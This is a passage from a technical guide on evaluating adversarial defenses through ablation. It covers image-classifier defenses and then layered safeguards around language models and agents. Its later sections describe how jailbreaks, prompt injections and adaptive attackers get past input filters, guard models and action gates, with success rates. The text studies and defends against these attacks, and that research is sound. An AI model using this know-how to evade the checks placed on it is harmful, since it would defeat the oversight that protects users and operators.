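| Traces of patterns planted during training | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Values in the classifier's dense layers | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Disagreement with a second classifier | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

In all four cases, most of the apparent conflict came from the attack. The last result shows that the pixel differences are a poor basis for detection, but it is a less direct test of the published system than the others, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's original ensemble with a small neural network.

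In the second row, the orthogonal attack succeeded less than half as often as the selective one, so an evaluator who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. At $\varepsilon = 0.031$ both attacks succeeded on every image, which suggests that the tighter limit left less room to satisfy both components and made the choice of search method matter more.

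Later detectors may be harder to separate from their classifiers. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) describes training a detector against an attacker who keeps adapting to it, so the detector can learn from images that fooled earlier versions.

For any such defense, the evaluator should save the attacked images and record which components each one fools. If one component accounts for nearly all the attack's failures, the next attack should concentrate on it. If the component that isn't fooled changes with the step size or loss weight, fooling one component is conflicting with fooling another. The evaluator should then try alternating between the components, searching between two partly successful images, or matching the features of an ordinary image. If none of these works, it may really be difficult to fool all the components at once.

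## Comparing the full defense with the trained model inside it

Many defenses add components to a classifier that adversarial training has already made robust. The robust accuracy of the full defense then includes whatever the training supplied. To find out what the additions contribute, the evaluator attacks the full defense $D$ and its base classifier separately, each with the strongest attack available, and estimates

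$$\text{gain} = R(D) - R(\varnothing)$$

Under its designers' adaptive attack, Mixup Inference seemed to gain about 15 points over its base classifier, which had been trained with a form of adversarial training. A better attack by Tramèr and colleagues cut that gain to 1.4 points (43.9% for the full defense against 42.5% for the base classifier). They stopped at 50 attack steps because the blending made each step computationally intensive, and thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower the figure further.

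Both measured accuracies are upper bounds, so a weak attack on the full defense makes the gain look too large, and a weak attack on the base classifier makes it look too small. The second error is usually minor when the base classifier is an ordinary adversarially trained network, because such a network is deterministic and differentiable. On five such models, an automated search for better attacks changed AutoAttack's results by less than 0.1 point. The base classifier's measured accuracy is then already fairly reliable. If a better attack lowers the full defense's accuracy to that level, no measurable gain is left, which is why this comparison so often settles whether the full defense adds robustness.

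### Nine defenses that adapt at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for nine defenses that run an optimization procedure or another iterative computation on every input. Some adjust the image before classifying it, and others adjust values inside the network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. The last column gives the time the full defense takes to classify an image, as a multiple of its base classifier's time.

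| Defense | Reported | Full defense, re-attacked | Base classifier | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Hedge defense | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| AID-Purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Contrastive purification | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
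| SOAP | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| ADP | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The first five defenses have robust base classifiers, and none of them gained anything. Four ended up 1.0 to 5.5 points below their base. The accuracy of the other four fell by more than half in relative terms, from 52% for ADP to 93% for SOAP. (The 34.5% for closed-loop control is what Croce and colleagues measured when they reproduced the original test. Its designers had reported 50%.)

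The table is better evidence that the additions don't help than that they do harm. Most of the figures come from 1,000 images, which gives each a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of one or two points could be chance. Hedge defense lost 2.0 points on the base classifier in the table, but it scored the same as a second classifier without it and gained 0.2 points on a third. The evidence of harm is stronger for AID-Purifier, which lost 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100.

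Several of the original evaluations relied on transferring attacks from the base classifier. Some of these tests were undermined because AutoAttack, by default, returns the original image when it fails to fool a model. SODEF passes the classifier's features through a differential equation meant to damp small disturbances. Its base classifier classifies 53.9% of images correctly under AutoAttack, so at least that share of the transferred images were unaltered, and SODEF scored 60.9% on the full set. Croce and colleagues instead kept the images that raised the base classifier's loss the most, whether or not they had fooled it, and SODEF's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

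Hedge defense takes 20 gradient steps that raise the loss for all classes at once, on the theory that a wrong label is easier to change than a right one. Croce and colleagues attacked a five-step version, using BPDA and averaging over four random starts, then tested the images on the 20-step version. Accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 65.9% on images made against the base classifier. AID-Purifier adjusts an image until a second network no longer classifies it as adversarial. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.0% on transferred images and 43.8% under a direct attack with BPDA. Contrastive purification takes 40 steps to make an image's features more like those of natural images. Croce and colleagues attacked it using BPDA and averaging over 16 draws.

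The anti-adversary defense can't add robustness. It adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already gives, so the label never changes, apart from rare rounding effects. An adversarial example for the base classifier is therefore also one for the full defense. The adjustment does change the scores, which misleads any attack that uses them. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that looks only at the predicted label, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy with and without the defense. Transferred examples lowered both figures to 63.7%, so the 66.6% in the table isn't the tightest bound.

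The remaining attacks dealt with the optimization loop in different ways:

- Closed-loop control adds corrections to each layer's output. Its designers argued that an attacker would have to steer those corrections to zero. Croce and colleagues treated the corrections as constants when computing the gradient, and the same 20-step PGD that had left accuracy at 34.5% now left 9.5%. APGD lowered it to 5.6%.
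- SOAP adjusts the image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. The attack averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the last one, and ran for 1,000 steps.
- ADP adds noise and removes it with a denoising network. The designers had approximated this with the identity, although it was differentiable. The new attack used the real gradient, averaged over 200 draws.
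- ATLD+ takes a single differentiable step, so APGD with 100 restarts could attack it directly.

### When the base classifier is too weak a comparison

ADP's gain of almost 34 points looks large only because its base classifier had no robustness. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture, which also had extra training data, keeps 59.2% accuracy under attack without ADP's 176-fold increase in running time. Similarly, AID-Purifier raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. A longer attack cut that to 25.0%, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training alone can exceed 40% there. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare the full defense with the best model that the same effort could have produced without the addition.

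ATLD+ shows why the base classifier also needs to be tested with a strong attack. Its designers trained the base classifier on an unusual kind of adversarial example, and it kept 65.40% accuracy under a 100-step attack but only 7.7% under APGD. The first figure was high because the classifier masked its gradients. An evaluator who trusted that figure would have wrongly blamed the test-time step for a loss of about 53 points.

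The earlier advice to try the base classifier's adversarial examples on the full defense also holds for language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests eight defenses against three attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. In eight of the 24 combinations, the attack developed on the undefended model did better than the one fitted to the defended model. In the other 16, the fitted attack did at least as well.

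Researchers still propose defenses that adapt at test time. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) presents one for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The defense changes each image by up to 4/255 to move CLIP's internal representation as far as possible from its starting point, and its designers call hedge defense its closest relative. *ATAC* (2025) proposes a rival defense and tests both with attacks tailored to each. One attack on the rival triggers its correction step while raising the loss of the whole pipeline. Since neither defense needs adversarial training, plain CLIP is an easy baseline to beat, and adversarially fine-tuned CLIP is a harder test.

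### How an addition can spoil adversarial training

So far the base classifier has been a finished model. If the designers ran adversarial training with the addition already in place, the addition may also have changed what the model learned. Adversarial training aims to solve

$$\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the designers use the image $a(x)$ that some attack finds and minimize $L(\theta, a(x), y)$ instead. If the addition makes that attack fail, $a(x)$ is far from the worst case, and the model learns to resist only weak attacks.

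The table shows four cases on CIFAR-10, with limits of about 8/255. All the models had some form of adversarial training.

| Addition | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Under a better attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers that keep only the largest values (k-winners-take-all) | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net's masking and reconstruction | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | about 50% |
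| Classification by a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% | more than 37% |

The k-winners-take-all network kept the top tenth of the values in each layer. Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss and found abrupt jumps even when they changed an image by less than 0.1%. A gradient is valid only on the tiny plateau between two jumps, and ordinary PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Their attack averaged the slope over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. It also reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training to 0%. The figure of over 40%, which they cite in their discussion of ME-Net, is for a ResNet-18, the same kind of network.

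ME-Net's designers trained it with PGD and BPDA, drawing a new random mask at each step. The same kind of attack reduced the trained model's accuracy to 50%. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 masks per step, accuracy fell to 32%. They thought the training attack had probably been too weak, which fits this drop. Training against the stronger attack would take about 40 times as many gradient computations. They estimated that adversarially training ME-Net's slower version would take about ten years on a single processor even with the weaker attack, so they didn't evaluate it.

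The designers' own results for thermometer encoding included a warning sign. Accuracy was 67% on adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model, lower than the 80% under the direct attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30% with BPDA and concluded that the model had adapted to a weak training attack. They also combined PixelDefend with an adversarially trained classifier and found no extra robustness, but in that case PixelDefend was added after training and did not harm the training itself.

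Each per-class detector was trained to reject adversarial images from other classes, but was not trained to accept adversarial images from its own class. An attacker could therefore lower the correct detector's score as well as raise an incorrect detector's score. Tramèr and colleagues suggested training every detector on adversarial examples of every class.

To separate these effects, the evaluator needs four models: one with neither adversarial training nor the addition, one with only adversarial training, one with only the addition, and one with both. Removing the addition from the finished model isn't enough, because the model's weights still reflect the spoiled training.

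### Losses that exist only during training

One of the ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues attacked has two extra terms in its training loss:

$$\sum_m L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_m(x), y) \;-\; \alpha H \;-\; \beta V^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss of each member $f_m$. $H$ is large when the ensemble's combined prediction spreads over many classes, and $V$ is large when the members disagree about the wrong classes. The designers hoped an image that fooled one member would then not fool the others.

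The original paper reported 48.4% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, using attacks with only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 26% by tripling the step size. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per image. They then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack a few times reduced it to 0%. They did not need to retrain the ensemble without the loss, because no robustness remained to attribute to the loss.

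When some robustness survives, the evaluator does have to retrain. Logit pairing is a good example because several groups tested it. Logits are a classifier's raw class scores, and adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when the scores for an image and its adversarial version differ:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, d\big(z(x),\, z(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

Here $\delta^*$ is the change found by the training attack, $z$ gives the logits and $d$ measures the distance between them. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that logit pairing raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%.

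Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, measured 0.6% accuracy under attack on the released model. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy considerably, and they used up to 1,000 steps. The loss surface was bumpier than an ordinary model's, so the attack took longer but still succeeded. The designers accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The attack therefore did not directly test the original claim.

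In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained models with and without each loss. They also tested two variants that take less compute. Clean logit pairing compares unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. The table gives accuracy in percent under their strongest attack. "Half" means half of each training batch was adversarial.

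| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Clean logit pairing | 4.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Logit squeezing | 5.0 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial logit pairing on ordinary training | 88.9 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Half adversarial | 88.2 | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Half adversarial, with adversarial logit pairing | 89.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| Fully adversarial | 88.0 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
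| Fully adversarial, with adversarial logit pairing | 85.7 | 6.4 | 16.5 |

The columns aren't comparable with each other because the attacks differed. The perturbation limit was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets, and the attack on Tiny ImageNet had to produce a particular wrong label.

The two losses that take little compute add almost nothing. Adversarial logit pairing adds 1.7 to 4.1 points to half adversarial training, but changes the results of full adversarial training by only −2.3 to 0.2 points. Pairing may partly substitute for adversarial training. Its penalty already uses adversarial images, so even the row on "ordinary" training includes some. An evaluator who compared that row with the top one would credit pairing with 88.9 points on MNIST, although adversarial training without pairing does about as well. Mosbach and colleagues tested 1,000 images per model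 and report one model per row, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

Weak attacks would have made logit squeezing look much more robust than it is. With default PGD settings, its accuracy on MNIST was 70.6%. More and larger steps reduced this to 39.0%, and 10,000 random restarts reduced it to 5.0%. The gradient-free attack SPSA left accuracy at 54.1%, so using it to check the default PGD result would have missed most of the drop.

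### What a retrained comparison has to hold fixed

Retraining introduces differences unrelated to the component. One released logit-pairing model kept 31.8% accuracy on Tiny ImageNet under the default attack, while the version that Mosbach and colleagues trained from scratch kept 17.2%. The released model had seen far more data because it started from a network trained on the full ImageNet. Architecture and training data affect robustness at least as much as most added components do. Croce and colleagues tested hedge defense on three classifiers whose robust accuracy without it ranged from 45.0% to 63.0%.

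The stopping point matters because a model's robustness can get worse late in adversarial training while its ordinary training loss is still improving. If one variant stops at its best point and the other runs to the end, the comparison measures the stopping rule. Tuning needs the same care because designers usually spend longer adjusting their own method than the baseline. The evaluator should give each variant a similar number of tuning trials and select the best trial using images kept out of the final test.

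Brooks, Davel and Mouton, in *Does simple trump complex?*, followed most of these rules. They compared two training losses that try to increase an image's margin, its distance from the nearest decision boundary. The simpler method estimates the margin from the logits $z$:

$$\text{margin} \approx \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\rVert_1}$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $j$ the strongest wrong one. The more complex method, DyART, searches for the nearest boundary point, penalizes small margins exponentially and begins with a period of ordinary training. It also calculates more accurately how the margin depends on the model's weights.

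Brooks and colleagues used the same network and CIFAR-10 split throughout, and left out the 10 million synthetic images and the weight averaging in the original DyART. They stopped each run at its best accuracy on 1,024 adversarial validation images, and tuned at least the learning rate for each variant. These are the results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ for the versions they selected for robustness:

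| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With an initial period of ordinary training | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With that period and the exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple loss with the boundary search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

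The simple loss with two additions beats DyART by almost 16 points under APGD alone, but has practically no robustness under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues nevertheless list the initial training period and the exponential penalty among elements that improve robustness. The AutoAttack results don't support this for the simple loss, though either element might help within DyART.

The formula suggests why APGD failed. Multiplying all the logits by ten multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so the margin stays the same. But to save computation, the simple method treats the bottom as a constant during training, so larger logits appear to give larger margins. Larger logits also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, and this version of APGD follows that gradient. Choosing models by their accuracy under the same attack would favour those that best mask this gradient.

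Brooks and colleagues credit DyART's success to its more accurate calculation of how the margin changes with the weights. The comparison fits this explanation, but they never added only that calculation to the simple loss. DyART combines it with everything else in the table, so we can't tell whether it would be enough alone.

### Additions that kept a gain

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, propose an addition that is unusually easy to evaluate, because it only changes the weights of the last layer. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that reach that layer and $\beta_c$ the weights for class $c$. The method finds the directions $u_i$ along which the features vary independently over the training images, with variance $\lambda_i$, and scores each one:

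$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c^{\top} u_i)^2$$

A direction scores highly if the features vary a lot along it and the class relies on it. The method keeps the $K$ highest-scoring directions for each class, makes them the columns of a matrix $\tilde U$, and replaces the weights $\beta$ with $\tilde U\tilde U^{\top}\beta$. This adds no randomness or running time, and the network stays differentiable, so there is little reason to expect AutoAttack to be less effective against this network than against the base classifier.

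Singh and colleagues applied it to existing adversarially trained models and compared it with two of the defenses above. The figures are accuracy under AutoAttack, with $K$ equal to the number of classes.

| Addition | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.53% | 31.08% |
| SODEF | 57.23% | 30.56% |
| Anti-adversary | 58.70% | 30.10% |
| Robust feature inference | 60.72% | 31.29% |

SODEF and the anti-adversary defense again fail to improve on their base classifiers. Robust feature inference gains 1.19 points on CIFAR-10, but this is probably an overestimate. When Singh and colleagues ran just one of AutoAttack's four methods, the search for the smallest successful change, accuracy fell to 60.21%. Robust accuracy can't be higher than accuracy under any single attack, so the gain is at most 0.68 points if the base figure is accurate. On CIFAR-100 the gain is only 0.21 points. Searching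 for the best $K$ raised accuracy to 61.02% on CIFAR-10 and 31.91% on CIFAR-100, but the base classifier had no such setting to tune.

In Singh and colleagues' transfer tests on a smaller adversarially trained network, examples made against the modified version reduced the base classifier's accuracy to 34.80%, while attacking the base directly with PGD reduced it only to 42.20%. In another case the figures were 3.92% and 40.01%. A transfer attack shouldn't beat a direct one, so the direct attack on the base was too weak, and the same attack may have been too weak on the modified version. Singh and colleagues instead took the results as a sign that their method makes the model stronger. The AutoAttack results are better evidence of a gain, though a small one.

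*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports larger gains from another change to already trained models, which suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. Applied to leading adversarially trained models, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10, from 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. But the suppression can also flatten the gradient, so an evaluator should check these gains with high-loss examples from the unmodified models and with an attack that bypasses the suppression on the backward pass.

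## Layered safeguards around language models

Companies often deploy a language model with several safeguards. An input filter screens what the model is about to read, training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and an output filter screens its answer. If the model is an agent that uses tools such as a browser or an email account, another check may have to approve each action. An evaluator can remove or replace these layers, much as they would a denoiser or detector around an image classifier.

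In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model reads while working for an innocent user. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Some papers report the defense success rate instead, which is 100% minus that figure.

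### What changes when the input is text

An attack on an image can follow the gradient by changing colour values in small steps. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an attacker can't change a token by a small amount, so attackers search for effective text instead. Some use gradients to pick promising token swaps and then test them, while others have a language model rewrite the text repeatedly and keep what works. Rewriting needs only the system's responses, so a filter with no usable gradient obstructs it much less than it would obstruct a gradient-based attack such as PGD.

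Text has no natural equivalent of the limit $\varepsilon$ either. The attacker can usually write anything, so evaluators limit the number of tries, and a success rate means little without that number. Evaluators also have to judge whether each attack worked, and they often use another language model for this, which can be wrong.

A refusal can come from any layer, and the evaluator may not be able to tell which one from the final output. But each filter gives a yes-or-no result that the evaluator can log. The evaluator should run every layer on every input, including inputs that an earlier layer blocked.

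### Counting the attacks that only one layer blocks

Let $b_i(x)$ be 1 if layer $i$ blocks the attack $x$ and 0 if not, counting the model's own refusal as a block. Over $N$ attacks $x_n$, the share that only layer $i$ blocks is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} b_i(x_n)\prod_{j\neq i}\big(1-b_j(x_n)\big)$$

If every unblocked attack succeeds, removing layer $i$ raises the attack success rate on this set by exactly $u_i$. The evaluator can compute the result for every other combination of layers from the same log, without new runs. Two filters that catch the same attacks, like the overlapping detectors P and Q, have no unique blocks, so the evaluator should also count the attacks that only a particular pair blocks. Counting the harmless requests that only one layer blocks shows how many false positives that layer adds.

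This shortcut works only for layers that either pass an input on unchanged or block it. If a layer rewrites text or changes the model's internal values, the evaluator has to run the system again without that layer.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, describe an agent that needs evidence for every action, and nothing its language model writes counts as evidence. Before the agent clicks a button, a fixed rule called the gate requires certificates that the button exists, matches the task and comes from a safe source. Separate programs issue these certificates after reading the page's code, its visible text and its accessibility tree, a description of the page meant for screen readers.

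They replayed 7,488 recorded tasks through the gate and, separately, through a defense that relies only on the prompt. The prompt defense let through 58.19% of the 4,805 unsafe actions, and the gate let through none. The counts for the two layers follow from those figures:

| Unsafe actions | Gate blocks | Gate allows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt defense blocks | 2,009 | 0 |
| Prompt defense allows | 2,796 | 0 |

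The gate blocked 2,796 attacks that the prompt defense missed, while the prompt defense blocked none that the gate missed. The prompt defense also stopped about 4% of the harmless tasks, all of which the gate allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore make an agent no safer on this set than using the gate alone, and would lower the maximum share of harmless tasks it could complete from 100% to 95.94%.

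That zero results partly from the experiment's design. Zhang and colleagues assumed in this replay that every certificate was correct, so the gate never received false information and no other layer could add anything. In a separate stress test, removing or renaming the data fields that one parser relied on got 428 of 600 attacks past it. A prompt defense might well be the only layer to block some attacks like those.

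Logging each layer also shows where one layer stops attacks that another misses. Even after the designers hardened the system, four of the five types of attack on the accessibility tree got past the accessibility-tree verifier every time. The gate still blocked all 400 of these attacks because it doesn't rely on that verifier alone. In a test that extracted evidence from actual page content, 40% of attacks that plant a false belief got through when the gate used a single verifier, and none did when it used all three.

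Removing a verifier can also make the agent less useful without changing its security. The gate blocks any action that lacks evidence, so it still stopped every unsafe action in another test when the text reader or the accessibility tree was removed. However, only 66.7% of harmless tasks succeeded. If a system blocks by default, testing an ablation only on attacks can make a necessary component look useless.

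### Which ablations used a new attack

Papers on four other recent systems include ablations. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) protects language models that use data from wearable motion sensors to recognise activities such as walking or falling. *Spider-Sense* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent watch for danger at four stages of its work. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's internal values while the model writes. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model that inspects web pages alongside a web agent.

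| System | Change between variants | Attack on each variant | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisAgent | One of three modules disabled | The same fifteen attacks | Detection accuracy |
| Spider-Sense | Sensing removed at one of four stages | The same benchmark | Attack success rate |
| TERM | One of four steps removed | The same seven sets of prompts | Defense success and refusals of harmless requests |
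| WARD | Training stages added in turn | Fixed tests, plus an adaptive attacker on the last two variants | Share of attacks detected, and attack success rate |

### Ablations with fixed attacks

AegisAgent has a sanitizer that cleans up the text, a verifier that checks the text against the sensor data, and a reasoner that plans and carries out repairs. The complete system had an average detection accuracy of 85%. Accuracy fell to 53–57% without the sanitizer, 46–49% without the verifier and 7–8% without the reasoner.

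Those losses are about 30, 37 and 77 points. They add up to roughly 145, but there were only 85 points to lose, so many detections must need more than one module. The reasoner may matter so much because the other modules' findings have little effect without it, so it would be wrong to credit the reasoner alone with 77 points.

Detection accuracy is also a poor indicator of how many attacks succeed. With one of the protected models, AegisAgent reached 93.0% detection accuracy, but 27.2% of attacks succeeded. The ablation doesn't show how much the attack success rate would rise without each module.

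Spider-Sense instructs the agent to look for signs of danger in the user's request, its own plan, its next action and tool results. If the agent flags one of these, a screening step compares it with a store of known attacks. If there is no close match, a language model examines it in more detail.

Removing Spider-Sense's sensing at any one stage raised the attack success rate, and at the action stage the increase was 29.9 points. That is about the whole gap at that stage between an undefended Qwen-max agent (40.0%) and the same agent with Spider-Sense (10.8%). Yu and colleagues conclude that no single checkpoint is enough, but they built their benchmark with attacks aimed at each of the four stages, so removing the check at one stage was likely to expose the attacks that enter there. Their attack software changes tool results according to the agent's current state, which isn't the same as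 adapting to the defense.

Removing the detailed examination from the screening step sharply lowered the defense score, while removing the quick comparison left safety about the same but made the system much slower. Some layers exist only to save time, so an ablation should also report running time.

All of this screening depends on the agent first becoming suspicious. *DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) uses a similar arrangement for models that accept images. It compares each request with stored harmful and harmless examples, and skips its other checks if the request looks harmless enough. In such designs, removing a later check doesn't affect attacks that never reached it. The evaluator should log how often the first step triggers the later checks, and test those checks with the first step set to always trigger them.

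TERM works inside the model, so logs of blocked requests can't replace an ablation. While a language model writes, its attention determines how much it draws on each earlier token. TERM measures how widely the attention spreads and subtracts the same measure for the prompt, which gives a deviation $d_t$ at step $t$. It then computes

$$\eta_t = \sigma\!\left(20\left(\frac{d_t}{\sqrt{v_t}} - 0.3\right)\right), \qquad \omega_t = \max(1 - 9C_t,\,-1)$$

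Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $v_t$ is a running average of the squared deviation, and $C_t$ is a running average of $\eta_t$. TERM multiplies one layer's contribution by $\omega_t$, so a value of 1 leaves the contribution unchanged and −1 reverses it. The table gives averages on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Variant | Defense success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 38.14% | 5.60% |
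| Complete TERM | 97.00% | 1.43% |
| Without dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ (normalization) | 40.86% | 4.63% |
| Without negative values of $\omega_t$ | 41.71% | 3.30% |
| Without subtracting the prompt's measure | 93.71% | 77.83% |
| Without the running average $C_t$ | 94.00% | 83.40% |

Without normalization, the defense is less than 3 points better than no defense. The formula suggests why. Suppose the deviation stays at 0.05, a figure invented for illustration. With normalization, the fraction settles at 1, $\eta_t$ is almost 1 and $\omega_t$ reaches −1. Without it, $\eta_t$ is $\sigma(20(0.05-0.3)) \approx 0.007$, so $\omega_t$ stays around 0.94 and TERM has almost no effect. Dang and colleagues kept the other settings the same in every variant. A threshold below 0.3 might have recovered much of the loss, so the result doesn't show that the defense needs normalization.

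The bottom two rows show why an ablation needs to include harmless requests. Each of those steps adds only about 3 points to defense success, but without either of them the model refuses most of the harmless requests in the test.

A layer that changes the model can also undo existing protection. When TERM was applied to the model Qwen3-14B, 15.85% of the attack prompts went from successful to blocked, while 8.62% went from blocked to successful. The net gain was about 7 points, but about 56 of the 650 attacks worked only because TERM was on. A filter that only blocks can't turn a single response from blocked to successful, so for layers like TERM the evaluator should compare outcomes prompt by prompt.

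### An ablation with an adaptive attacker

The WARD guard reads a page's code and a screenshot, then labels the page harmless or malicious. Cao and colleagues first trained it on about 177,000 examples from real websites and simulated platforms, then added attacks that address the guard itself and try to influence its verdict. Finally, they trained it against an adaptive attacker, a language model that writes an injection, receives the guard's verdict and reasoning, and tries again with a record of what worked. A separate check discards attempts that are no longer harmful.

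The table gives results for the smaller of two guards.

| Training so far | Ordinary attacks detected | Detected when page code also addresses the guard | Adaptive attacks that succeeded within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites and simulated platforms | 98.80% | 62.18% | not run |
| Plus attacks on the guard | 99.33% | 100% | 28.75% |
| Plus the adaptive attacker | 99.60% | 100% | 5.62% |

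The final stage cuts the adaptive attacker's success rate by 23 points, but it seems to add almost nothing on the fixed tests because detection was already close to 100%. With the larger guard, the success rate falls similarly, from 21.88% to 3.12%. An evaluator who ran only the fixed tests would probably have dropped this stage as unnecessary.

The adaptive attacker in the test used the same language model and procedure as the one in training, so some of the 23 points may come from familiarity with this attacker. Cao and colleagues reply that the test used unfamiliar websites and allowed ten tries instead of five. Those changes make the test harder, but it still uses the same kind of attacker. They also didn't run the adaptive attacker on the earliest variant, so the attacker's results can't show what training on attacks against the guard contributed.

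A test with a different attacker helps with the first problem. On PIArena, a separate testing platform, another language model rewrote injections over several rounds in response to the defense. It succeeded against the smaller WARD guard in 3.23% of cases. But the test covered only finished guards, so it doesn't show how much of this robustness came from the final training stage.

### What fixed attacks leave unknown

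A fixed-attack ablation is a series of transfer tests. It measures $A(S,T)$, where $T$ is often the undefended model, but the evaluator wants $A(S,S)$. The results for AegisAgent, Spider-Sense and TERM show which components stop the attacks in those collections, but not how many of those attacks would succeed if an attacker rewrote them.

The difference can be very large. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses using gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. The PIArena test gave similar results for two of the three other guards that Cao and colleagues included:

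| Guard | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 92.21% |
| PromptGuard | 92.14% |
| DataSentinel | 45.71% |

Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller version of the same effect with a language-model judge that approves or rejects an agent's actions. The judge stopped all 40 unsafe actions in a standard test, but allowed 7 of 30 unsafe actions in tasks they designed to exploit its reasoning about whom to trust. The samples are small, so the true rate at which it allows unsafe actions in such tasks could be from about 12% to 41%.

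Ablating a defense against a fixed set of attacks can overstate or understate a layer's importance. A filter will look more important than it is if it recognises familiar wording that an attacker could easily change. If the other layers already catch every attack in the set, a layer will look redundant even though it might be the only one to stop a new attack. A unique-block count has the same limits, because its log contains only attacks that someone has already written.

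To find out what a layer contributes against an attacker who adapts, the evaluator has to attack the system with and without that layer, allowing the same number of tries and the same feedback in both cases. The evaluator can then apply the transfer test described earlier to the attacks that succeed without the layer.

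## Checking the attack and reporting the ablation

Every result in an ablation depends on the attack that produced it, so an evaluator should test the attacks before comparing variants. For defenses with several components, the 2019 checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends first attacking a similar model without the defense to confirm that the attack works, and then removing components in combination. It also recommends that the designers explain why the components help each other.

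### Starting with a model that should fail

The similar model should keep any component the designers added for reasons other than robustness. Suppose added noise makes a classifier less confident, and the designers multiply its scores by ten to compensate. The evaluator should remove the noise, keep the multiplication and attack the result. The multiplication isn't meant to make the model robust, so accuracy should fall to about zero. If it stays high, the multiplication is probably flattening the loss, and the evaluator should use a different loss in the attack before measuring anything else.

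The same reasoning applies to a defense's settings. If the designers believe that raising some constant strengthens the defense, lowering it far enough should make the model easy to attack. An attack on a randomized defense should succeed when the evaluator fixes the random values, and succeed less often as the evaluator gradually restores the randomness. Anyone who invents a new attack should first try it on a defense that is already broken.

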